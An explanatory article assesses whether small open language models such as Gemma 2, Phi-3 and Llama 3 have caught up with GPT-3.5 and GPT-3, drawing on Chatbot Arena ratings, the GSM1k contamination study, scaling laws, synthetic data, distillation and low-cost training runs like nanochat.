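Chatbot Arena tests OpenAI's worry about convincing prose more directly than the developers' exams do, because its visitors judge complete answers to their own requests. Researchers outside the labs have written a new version of GSM8K to find out how much models' scores depend on having seen the questions before. The two checks overturn different wins by small models over GPT-3.5.

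### How votes become ratings

The research organisation LMSYS opened the Arena in April 2023. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and picks a winner, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, who ran the site, reported in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that it had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024. They found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

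LMSYS turns the votes into a rating for each model. If d is model A's rating minus model B's, then

expected win rate of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model is expected to win 50% of the time against a model with an equal rating, 64% with a lead of 100 points, and 91% with a lead of 400. Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 50 points to every rating would not change these percentages.

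Chess federations use the same formula, but they calculate ratings differently. Their system, Elo, adjusts both players' ratings after each game. Recent games therefore count for more, which suits people because their play improves or declines, but a model with fixed weights doesn't change. LMSYS's post *Chatbot Arena* (December 2023) replaced Elo with the Bradley–Terry method, which takes all the votes together and finds the ratings that make them most probable. This method can rank two models that have never been compared directly by using the opponents they share. It also gives each rating a margin of error that shrinks as votes come in.

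### Gemma 2 2B against GPT-3.5

Google wrote on 31 July 2024 that Gemma 2 2B "surpasses all GPT-3.5 models" on the Arena. The model's rating was 1126 in *Gemma 2* and 1130 in Analytics India Magazine. Nanda and colleagues gave its margin of error under their chart as 10 points either way. GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613 was rated 1116, with a margin of 3 or 4 points.

A 10-point lead gives an expected win rate of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.025)), or 51.4%. Allowing for the full margin of error in both ratings, the true win rate could be from 49.6% to 53.4%. It would take about 4,600 head-to-head votes, with no ties, to distinguish 51.4% from an even split at 95% confidence. The lead over the older version 0314, which SiliconANGLE (2024) listed at 1106, was 20 points, or a 53% win rate, which was probably a real difference but one that few users would notice.

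Google's model ranked higher, as the company wrote, but "level with the best of them" would have been more accurate. Even a tie was impressive for a model with 2.6 billion parameters.

The tie doesn't hold for difficult requests. The site's operators, by then called LMArena, also publish a ranking that counts only votes on hard prompts. The table shows some of the ratings in the *Text Arena* on 16 October 2025, with win rates calculated from the formula.

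| Model | Rating on hard prompts | Expected win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo 0125 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1312 ± 7 | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1281 ± 17 | 58% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1251 ± 6 | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 0125 | 1222 ± 7 | |
| Llama 3 8B | 1214 ± 6 | 49% |
| Phi-3-small (7B) | 1183 ± 9 | 44% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1180 ± 6 | 44% |
| Phi-3-mini (June 2024) | 1170 ± 11 | 43% |
| Phi-3-mini (April 2024) | 1147 ± 9 | 39% |

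The whole scale has shifted since 2024, so only the gaps between models in this list are meaningful. Gemma 2 2B trails GPT-3.5 by 42 points, far more than the margin of error. Gemma 2 9B beats GPT-3.5, and Llama 3 8B is about level with it. Google's newer Gemma 3 4B beats GPT-3.5 more clearly than Gemma 2 9B does, with fewer than half the parameters. Both Phi-3 models score below GPT-3.5, although Phi-3-small narrowly led it across Microsoft's twenty tests.

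### What voters reward

After chat training, Gemma 2 2B scored 56.1 on MMLU, 15 points below the 71.4 that Microsoft measured for GPT-3.5. The test set-up can't explain a gap that large, because Gemma 2 2B's scores had a standard deviation of only 2.1 points when the Gemma Team tried twelve combinations of prompt format and scoring method. Phi-3-small scored 75.7 on MMLU, nearly 20 points above Gemma 2 2B, yet voters rate the two the same on hard prompts.

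MMLU tests school and professional knowledge. Arena users may ask for a polite email, a limerick or a packing list, which mainly require a model to write fluently and follow instructions. Users who ask factual questions often don't know the answers, so they may vote for a response that is confident but wrong.

Presentation also affects judgements of answers. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the organisers reported that the ranking changed when they corrected for answer length and for formatting such as headings and bullet points. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added a correction for positive tone, but warned that a positive tone and a good answer may tend to go together. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers. These judges rated answers with factual errors above answers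 that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

Developers can also train a model on the kind of request that Arena visitors make. The Gemma Team tuned Gemma 2 partly on the prompts, but not the answers, from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations that LMSYS had gathered from the public. This is sensible training for a chat assistant, but it makes a good Arena rating weaker evidence of ability at other tasks.

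Voters became harder to please, perhaps because they had grown used to better models, but this did not make 2024 comparisons between GPT-3.5 and newer models unfair. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, however, the stronger model's share showed no trend, so voters had not changed their minds about which model was better.

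### The dispute over the Arena's fairness

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused the Arena's operators of favouring a few large companies. The researchers acknowledged that several of them worked at Cohere, which enters its own models. Their main complaint was that the operators let some developers test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google in early 2025.

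Choosing the highest of many ratings inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each measured rating is the model's true rating plus some luck, and the highest measurement tends to be the luckiest. To show how large the luck can be, researchers entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two entries received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097.

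LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, pointing out that the two ratings of the identical model were within each other's margins of error. They wrote that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, under a policy that had been public since March 2024. They rejected a simulation in which private testing added 100 points or more, because the researchers had chosen the spread between versions themselves. Their own estimate was about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive. The operators promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions at once, they would label the rating "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes.

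The operators are right about the simulation. Singh and colleagues give two inconsistent results for it, about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 from 20. But the operators' own figure of 11 points is slightly more than Gemma 2 2B's entire lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613. Google tested Gemma 2 2B on the site before release, under the name "guava-chatbot", according to Analytics India Magazine. If Google chose that version from several candidates, luck may account for part of the lead, though 50 candidates would be a lot for a model this small.

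Another complaint suggests that the Arena underrates some open models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of Arena-style requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result is weak evidence about human voters. If the researchers are right, open models from smaller developers should have somewhat higher ratings. This does not apply to Gemma, since Google was one of the favoured companies.

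### New arithmetic problems

Exams have a different weakness, called contamination. Test questions, or close copies of them, can end up in a model's training text and inflate its score. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so later models may have been trained on its questions.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested for this by commissioning a new exam, GSM1k. They worked at Scale AI, which produces training data and tests for AI developers. They showed human writers three GSM8K problems at a time and asked for new ones that took the same number of steps, written without help from any language model. A second person solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem on which the two answers differed. They kept 1,205 of the 2,108 drafts, choosing them so that the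 sizes of the answers also matched those in GSM8K.

The new exam had to be as hard as the old one, or a lower score would prove nothing. The team ran three checks:

- They showed people four GSM8K problems and one new problem and asked them to pick the odd one out. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new exam may be slightly easier.
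- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, scored about the same on both exams.

The researchers then gave both exams to dozens of models, using the same program and five worked examples for each question. The results are also the best independent comparison between GPT-3.5 and small open models in a single set-up. The table shows some of the scores as percentages. The drops were calculated from unrounded scores.

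| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 32.4 | 27.4 | 5.1 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Gemma 7B (first generation) | 51.9 | 47.6 | 4.3 |
| phi-2 (2.7B) | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B (chat) | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 75.0 | 0.9 |

Phi-3-mini beats GPT-3.5 by 2.8 points on the old GSM8K questions, where Microsoft reported a lead of 4.4 points. On the new questions it trails by 0.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the two are level. Llama 3 8B is about level with GPT-3.5 on the old questions and six points behind on the new ones.

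Nearly every Phi and Mistral model did worse on the new problems, whatever its size, whereas the strongest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did about as well on both exams. To find out whether leaked questions were the cause, the researchers measured how predictable each model found the text of the GSM8K test:

predictability = log P(question text) ÷ number of characters

A model usually predicts a text better if the text was in its training data. Models that predicted the GSM8K questions better tended to have larger drops in score, but the link was modest and had clear exceptions. One Mistral-based maths model lost 7 points although it did not predict the questions especially well. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K questions in their training data, yet their scores barely dropped. Zhang and colleagues concluded that leaked questions were only part of the explanation. Developers may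 also have trained on problems very like those in GSM8K, or picked the version of their model that scored best on it.

Most of the small models' skill at arithmetic carried over to new problems. Phi-2 still solved half of them, close to the 54.4% solved by Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters.

Epoch AI's *Gemma 2B* lists a score of 109 on Epoch's combined index for an open model that Meta released on 18 April 2024. The model's exam results identify it as Llama 3 8B. The June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo score 106 and 117. The index, the votes on hard prompts and Microsoft's average all place Llama 3 8B near GPT-3.5 or a little below it.

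### Facts that small models don't store

The Decoder reported that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, grew suspicious of the Arena partly because small models "with little to no real-world knowledge" were ranking near the top. His complaint fits Microsoft's results, in which the small models trailed GPT-3.5 by the most on trivia.

The main reason is that the weights have too little room. Phi-3-mini was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, or about 13 terabytes of text at roughly four characters per token. The compressed phone version takes up about 1.9 gigabytes, roughly a seven-thousandth as much, so training has to discard nearly everything. A rule of grammar or a method for long division helps predict millions of different passages, so the model learns it early and thoroughly. The birthplace of a minor footballer helps with only a handful, and the model can't infer it from anything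 else it has learned. GPT-3, compressed the same way, would have 46 times as much room for such facts.

The three Gemma 2 models show the pattern, since one team built and tested them all. These are the base models' scores as percentages, from *Gemma 2*. Natural Questions consists of real queries typed into Google. The models had to answer both these and the TriviaQA questions from memory.

| Test | 2B | 9B | 27B |
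|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA (social common sense) | 51.9 | 53.4 | 53.7 |
| PIQA (practical know-how) | 78.4 | 81.7 | 83.2 |
| TriviaQA | 60.4 | 76.6 | 83.7 |
| Natural Questions | 17.1 | 29.2 | 34.5 |

Going from 2B to 27B parameters adds less than 5 points on either common-sense test, but it adds 23 points on TriviaQA and doubles the score on Natural Questions. The larger models were also trained on more text (13 trillion tokens for the largest and 2 trillion for the smallest), so size may not be the only cause. The first Gemma 2B scored 53.2 on TriviaQA, seven points below its successor of about the same size, so size doesn't fully determine how well a model answers factual questions.

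GPT-3.5 scored 85.8 on TriviaQA in Microsoft's tests, close to 88%, the best score of any model that Epoch AI tracks. Gemma 2 9B scored 76.6 in Google's tests, which used a different set-up. Mistral 7B scored 62.5 in Google's tests and 75.2 in Microsoft's, a bigger gap than the one between Gemma 2 9B and GPT-3.5, so it is unclear whether Gemma 2 9B knows as many facts as GPT-3.5. Llama 3 8B and the Phi-3 models, which Microsoft tested alongside GPT-3.5, clearly know fewer.

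A search engine lets a model read an answer instead of recalling it, and small models read well. On BoolQ, where the model answers a yes-or-no question about a given passage, Phi-3-mini scored 1.9 points below GPT-3.5 and Phi-3-small scored 5.7 points above it. On TriviaQA, Phi-3-mini was 21.8 points below. So search could probably close most of the gap on questions that a single web page answers. But the model would still have to write a good query and ignore bad results, which BoolQ doesn't test, and Microsoft gave only one example of search working. Search also requires a network connection, so a phone user would lose the benefit of running the model offline.

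Weak recall of facts matters a lot to someone who wants a reliable assistant, but it is little protection against the misuse that OpenAI feared in 2019, because a fake news story doesn't need accurate facts.

### Which claims survive

The claims about GPT-2 survive easily. Phi-1.5 has fewer parameters than GPT-2 and solved 27.4% of the new arithmetic problems, while GPT-2 solved 0.7%.

The Arena's votes concern later chat models, so they can't show whether small models have passed GPT-3. The largest drop in the GSM1k results was 8 points, which suggests a rough allowance for contamination. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B leads GPT-3 by nearly 23 points and Qwen2.5 7B by 30, so both would still be ahead after a drop twice that size. Qwen2.5-0.5B leads by only 3.6 points, which contamination could account for. The smallest models that have convincingly passed GPT-3 on MMLU therefore have a few billion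 parameters. One example is Gemma 2 2B, which scored 52.2 before chat training, though its lead only just exceeds the allowance.

The evidence that a 2024 model passed GPT-3.5 is strongest for Gemma 2 9B. Voters prefer it on hard prompts, and it led on nine of thirteen tests in Microsoft's tables. Its 6.8-point lead on GSM8K would shrink but not disappear if its score fell as much on new problems as the first Gemma 7B's did. Phi-3-mini's win at arithmetic becomes a tie. Gemma 2 2B's win in the votes also becomes a tie, and it loses on hard prompts.

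Qwen2.5 7B's 30-point lead over GPT-3.5 on competition maths is harder to judge, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test the Qwen model and cite earlier research suggesting that the MATH exam is substantially contaminated too. Still, the lead is nearly four times the largest drop they found on GSM1k, so most of it would remain even if contamination had inflated Qwen's score by that much.

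## How models became smaller without becoming weaker

Developers have gotten more capability from each parameter in four ways. They train small models on far more text per parameter, filter that text or generate it with larger models, train small models to imitate larger ones, and finish by training the small models to follow instructions. Most recent small models combine several of these methods, but researchers have tested each one more or less separately.

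### More text for each parameter

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. Researchers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between training a large model on little text and training a smaller one on more.

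OpenAI chose the large model, training GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues had supported this choice in 2020, advising developers with ten times as much compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Other labs did much the same. DeepMind, Google's AI lab, trained its 280-billion-parameter Gopher model on 300 billion tokens too.

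In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) showed that training very large models on relatively little text was a poor use of money. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes within each. For every budget, error fell as the models got larger, reached a minimum, and then rose because the larger models had to be trained on fewer tokens. As the budget grew, the best model size and the best amount of text grew at about the same rate, so the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter.

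They also fitted a formula to their results, in which E, A, B, α and β are constants:

prediction error ≈ E + A ÷ parameters^α + B ÷ tokens^β

A language model's error is the sum of three terms. The first, E, is the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The second comes from having too few parameters, and the third from having seen too little text. More text shrinks only the third term, so a small model gains less and less from each extra trillion tokens.

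Kaplan's team had given different advice partly because its method underestimated short training runs. It judged them by looking at long runs partway through, before the training program had reduced the size of its adjustments to the parameters. Runs planned to be short would have performed better.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their own rule at full scale. They used the same compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. It also answered more factual questions from memory, scoring 35.5% on Natural Questions against Gopher's 28.2%. So at that size, the amount of training text limited the model's knowledge more than the number of parameters did. The gain over Gopher on HellaSwag was only 1.6 points.

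Chinchilla and Gopher are the only two comparable runs at that scale, and they used different algorithms to adjust their parameters. But Chinchilla's advantage was large and appeared on nearly every test, so the main conclusion holds.

Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, training compute is 6 × 20 × parameters². Setting that equal to GPT-3's compute gives a model of about 51 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. OpenAI could therefore have used the same compute to build a better model at less than a third of GPT-3's size, though it would still have been far too large for a phone.

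### Cheap to run, expensive to train

Training a model on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). This rule doesn't account for running costs, which favour a smaller model trained for much longer. Almost all recent models with about 7 billion parameters were trained on far more tokens per parameter than that, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024).

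The table applies the rule of thumb for compute to GPT-3, Chinchilla and six small models. The Qwen2.5 figures are upper limits.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (10²³ FLOP) | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1.4 | 20 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 | 15 | 1,900 | 7.2 | 2.3 |
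| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.6 | up to 18 | up to 2,400 | up to 8.2 | up to 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2 | 8 | 870 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Phi-3-small | 7 | 4.8 | 690 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 | 3.3 | 870 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 | 2 | 770 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

Meta used more than twice as much compute to train Llama 3 8B as OpenAI used for GPT-3, so "small" refers only to the compute needed to run the model.

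Llama 3 8B took 4 × 10²³ FLOP more to train than GPT-3, but it needs far less compute to run. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, which is 350 billion for GPT-3 and 16 billion for Llama 3 8B. The savings match the extra training compute once users have run about 1.2 trillion tokens through the model, less than a tenth of the number Meta trained it on.

Llama 3 8B also took slightly more compute than Chinchilla and scored about the same on MMLU (66.6% in the Qwen team's tests), with roughly a ninth of the parameters. Meta had in effect trained a smaller model for longer. This approach has diminishing returns. *Gemma 2* reports that the latest small models needed up to 15 trillion tokens to improve on the best earlier results by less than one or two per cent.

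Training on more text can't explain the performance of the smallest models in the table. Phi-3-mini beat GPT-3 with a quarter of its training compute, and Gemma 2 2B narrowly beat it with a tenth, so their developers must have got more out of each operation. The table counts only the compute for the small models themselves and leaves out the help both developers had from larger models.

### Better text, some of it written by GPT-3.5

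Microsoft's Phi models are the best evidence that the choice of training text matters. In *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues described the first, phi-1, which has 1.3 billion parameters and writes short Python programs. They argued that most public code teaches a model little, because much of it is settings and boilerplate or depends on other files that the model can't see.

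The researchers began with 35 million files of public code, about 35 billion tokens. GPT-4 graded roughly 100,000 of the files for educational value to a student learning to program. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on those grades, used it to sort the remaining files, and kept about 6 billion tokens.

GPT-3.5 wrote the remaining material, almost a billion tokens of Python textbooks and 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions. A language model tends to write the same few lessons when given the same request repeatedly, so the researchers varied the topic and intended reader of each textbook passage and the function name in each exercise.

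They tested the ingredients one at a time on a model with 350 million parameters, using HumanEval, the test of short Python programs:

| Training text for the 350-million-parameter model | HumanEval score |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered public code | 12.2% |
| Filtered code | 17.7% |
| Filtered code and GPT-3.5's textbooks | 20.1% |

The unfiltered run stopped improving after about 200 billion tokens. The filtered run reached a higher score with fewer than half as many.

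The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 29% after training on the filtered code and textbooks. After a further seven hours of training on the exercises, it scored 50.6%, above the 47% OpenAI had reported for GPT-3.5. A student model can beat its teacher on a narrow task if all its capacity goes to that task. But the exercises had the same format as HumanEval, in which the model completes a function from its name and description. The researchers removed exercises that were too close to the test questions, but practice with the format probably still accounts for some of the jump. The improvement from 12.2% to 20.1% is better evidence that good text helps in general.

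Microsoft extended the method from code to general knowledge with phi-1.5, which beat GPT-2 on common sense and arithmetic. Li and colleagues added about 20 billion tokens of new synthetic text on science, daily life and how other people think, starting from 20,000 topics they had selected. The only training text not written by a language model was phi-1's 6 billion tokens of filtered code. Phi-1.5 also reused the textbooks GPT-3.5 had generated, so it overtook the larger GPT-2 partly because it was trained on the output of a later GPT model.

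Microsoft's researchers trained Phi-3-mini on a more ordinary mix of heavily filtered web pages and synthetic text. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* does not name the model that wrote the synthetic text. Training had two phases, first on mostly web text for general knowledge, then on synthetic text mixed with even more heavily filtered web text for reasoning. The researchers deliberately removed some facts, such as the result of one day's Premier League match, which they wrote might be useful to a very large model but takes up capacity that a small one could use for reasoning. This choice partly explains Phi-3-mini's poor score on trivia.

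The comparison with Llama 3 8B suggests the method works. Phi-3-mini has half the parameters and took about a tenth of the training compute, yet it scored more than two points higher on average across Microsoft's twenty tests. However, Llama 3 8B did better on trivia and with voters on hard prompts, so Microsoft's method favours the skills that exams measure.

This training text also favours small models. Microsoft trained a 14-billion-parameter version on it, but the MMLU score rose only 2.3 points from 7 billion to 14 billion parameters, compared with 6.9 points from 3.8 billion to 7 billion. The researchers suspected that the mixture of text needed more work to suit the larger model.

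### Imitating a larger model

Distillation means training a smaller model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Training on textbooks that GPT-3.5 wrote is a loose form of it, because the student learns only from the words the teacher wrote. Google used a stricter form for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, in which the student also learns from the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next token.

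Suppose the training text reads "He poured the soup into a bowl." In ordinary training the student learns only that "bowl" came next. A teacher might give "bowl" 60%, "pan" 15%, "mug" 10% and "sock" almost nothing, so a single sentence teaches the student about many words. The student's parameters change so as to reduce this quantity:

loss = −Σ P(teacher gives token x) × log P(student gives token x)

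The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly.

The Gemma Team tested the effect of a teacher model by training a 2-billion-parameter model twice on 500 billion tokens, once without a teacher and once with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The model averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks without the teacher and 67.7 with it. The team also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better.

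| Student's parameters | Perplexity, ordinary training | Perplexity, with a 7B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 23 | 21 |
| 400 million | 19 | 17 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 15 |

On this measure, a 400-million-parameter model distilled from a teacher did as well as an ordinary model with a billion parameters, so distillation allowed a 2.5-fold reduction in size.

The released models show a similar gain, but its cause is less clear. Gemma 2 2B averaged 48.7 across 17 tests, compared with 44.2 for the first Gemma 2B, although Google trained the newer model on 2 trillion tokens instead of 3 trillion. Google credited distillation, but it had also changed the model's design.

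Distillation may improve reasoning more than factual recall. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reports this for distillation done between the main training run and chat training. That would fit the small models' weakness at trivia, though the second Gemma 2B gained seven points on TriviaQA.

Running the teacher also takes a lot of compute, because it has to process every token that the student learns from. If Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was the teacher of the 9B model, as the team's description implies, running it over 8 trillion tokens took about 2 × 27 billion × 8 trillion, or 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about as much as training the 9B model. Training the 27B model had already taken about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than six times what GPT-3 took.

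### How much the small models owe to closed ones

Meta, Google and Microsoft all had large models to help them build small ones, but not all of them used OpenAI's. Google used its own model as the teacher. Microsoft used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for phi-1, and reused GPT-3.5's text for phi-1.5. Some of the models that caught up with OpenAI's API-only systems therefore relied partly on those systems' output.

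GPT-3.5 may have been hard to replace in 2023, when few open models could write a sound textbook. Microsoft's researchers also kept secret some details of how they generated their text, so outsiders could not repeat the work exactly. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes generating textbook-style chapters with the open model Mistral 7B, on topics chosen from random keywords in a public collection of web pages. This shows that the method no longer requires a closed model, though not that Mistral 7B's textbooks are as good as GPT-3.5's.

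Google's stricter form of distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which a developer can easily get only from a model it can run itself. Microsoft's looser form needs only the teacher's text, which any API customer receives. Withholding a model's weights therefore makes the stricter form harder but doesn't prevent the looser one if the model is available through an API.

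### Training to follow instructions

After the main training run, a model only continues text. If a user asks it for a recipe, it may reply with more requests for recipes, because lists of requests are common on the web. Developers correct this with a much shorter stage of training.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained its models to follow instructions. People first wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained the model on these. They then had people rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, they adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model rated highly.

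They tried this on GPT-3-style models of three sizes and asked people to compare how the models answered requests like those OpenAI's API customers sent. People preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. So by March 2022, OpenAI itself had shown that people could prefer a model smaller than GPT-2 over GPT-3.

Much of the gain came from getting a model to attempt the task, though, and the small model did not know more than GPT-3. People preferred the full-size instruction-trained model to plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. Showing GPT-3 what to do therefore removed some of its apparent weakness.

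Instruction training can also add skill. Alibaba's chat training added about 26 points to Qwen2.5 7B's score on competition maths, though instruction training raised Gemma 2 2B's MMLU score by only 4 points. Larger models help at this stage too. For Gemma 2, a larger teacher model generated most of the sample answers, and the reward model was about ten times the size of the model being trained.

Instruction tuning makes some comparisons unfair. Comparing a small chat model with the original GPT-3 credits the small model with an improvement that OpenAI later made to its own models too. Comparisons with GPT-3.5 avoid this problem because OpenAI had also trained GPT-3.5 to follow instructions.

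### Retraining GPT-2 for $73

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has measured the combined effect of improvements since 2019 on a model like GPT-2. His project nanochat is a small set of open programs that train a language model from scratch. In January 2026, he reported in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* that a model costing less than $100 to train had scored 0.2585 on CORE, an average over 22 tests, compared with GPT-2's 0.2565.

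He estimated the original cost from reports that OpenAI had used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, at a cloud price of $8 an hour each:

32 × 168 × $8 ≈ $43,000

Karpathy's own run took 3.04 hours on a rented machine with eight H100 chips. At about $24 an hour, it cost $73, about 600 times less than the original GPT-2 training run. Neither figure includes failed attempts or salaries. He attributed the drop to better chips, software, training methods and text, without saying how much each contributed.

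He and others have since made it faster. nanochat's *Leaderboard* gives the steps, and the costs below assume the same $24 an hour.

| Date (2026) | Hours | Cost | Score | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | $73 | 0.2585 | baseline for the later runs |
| 2 February | 2.91 | $70 | 0.2578 | arithmetic with 8-bit numbers |
| 5 February | 2.76 | $66 | 0.2602 | more text in each training step |
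| 3 March | 2.02 | $48 | 0.2571 (average of 7 runs) | a different collection of training text |
| 9 March | 1.80 | $43 | 0.2690 (average of 5 runs) | changes found by AI agents |

On 14 March the record fell to 1.65 hours, or about $40, according to RepoPilot, a site that summarises code projects. The biggest saving came from changing the training text, as with phi-1. The gains of 9 March came from AI agents that had experimented on their own with a model half as deep.

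The January result was effectively a tie. When Karpathy ran the 3 March version seven times, the scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677 and three were below GPT-2's, so a lead of 0.002 from one run could easily be luck. The 9 March version's average is far enough ahead to count as a win.

Nanochat provides evidence about cost but little about how far a model can shrink. The January model trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and Karpathy had set the run to use 12 tokens for each parameter outside its lookup tables, which implies about 730 million such parameters. The tables store extra information about each token in the vocabulary. Including them brings the total to about 1.4 billion parameters, close to GPT-2's 1.5 billion, based on the model dimensions listed in Wang's *Nanochat* (2026). Karpathy's much lower figure for the tables brings it to about 0.9 billion.

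Karpathy's result also doesn't show what copying GPT-2 would have cost in 2019. He had chips, training text and methods that didn't exist then, and he knew what score to aim for. Even the original $43,000 would not have stopped a company or a well-funded laboratory, which fits with OpenAI's finding that several groups had replicated GPT-2 within six months. CORE also measures correct answers on tests, while OpenAI was worried about fluent prose. The introduction to nanochat compares talking to the trained model to talking to "a kindergartener".

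Results in a related contest depend heavily on the target, which is a fixed level of prediction accuracy. Entrants race to train a model to reach it, starting from a design the size of the smallest GPT-2. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by giving the model hints from stored statistics about short sequences of words. This is a clever way to predict text, but a model that relies on stored statistics for its predictions hasn't learned everything the smallest GPT-2 learned.

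A hobbyist can now afford to train a model much better than GPT-2, but not one as good as the small models from large companies. In *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, Vergnes (2026) describes training a model almost exactly the size of Phi-3-mini, alone, in 43 hours. It scored 0.384 on CORE, compared with 0.2565 for GPT-2. He used 65 billion tokens, about a fiftieth of what Microsoft used for Phi-3-mini. At his price per token, Phi-3-mini's main run would cost about $50,000, a little more than the estimate for GPT-2 in 2019. The $50,000 excludes the synthetic text, the failed experiments and the staff.

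## How long each withheld model stayed ahead

OpenAI expected other developers to catch up with it. A withheld model's lead is the time from its first appearance to the release of the first open model that equals it on a stated measure. GPT-2 led for about six months and GPT-3 for two to three and a half years. GPT-3.5 led for eight to 27 months, depending on the measure and on how small the open model had to be.

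| First open model to equal it | GPT-2 (14 February 2019) | GPT-3 (28 May 2020) | GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT, 30 November 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of similar size, where the size is known | OpenGPT-2, August 2019: 6 months | GLM-130B, August 2022: 26 months | Llama 2 70B, July 2023: 8 months |
| With 10 billion parameters or fewer | OpenGPT-2: 6 months | Llama 2 7B, July 2023: 38 months | Llama 3 8B, April 2024: 17 months |
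| Small enough for a phone | OpenGPT-2: 6 months | Phi-2, December 2023: 42 months | Phi-3-mini, April 2024: 17 months |

The GPT-2 column uses the replicators' own tests of how well their model predicted text. The GPT-3 column uses MMLU scores for base models only, because GPT-3's score comes from a base model. The GPT-3.5 column uses Epoch AI's combined index, with the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo representing the series.

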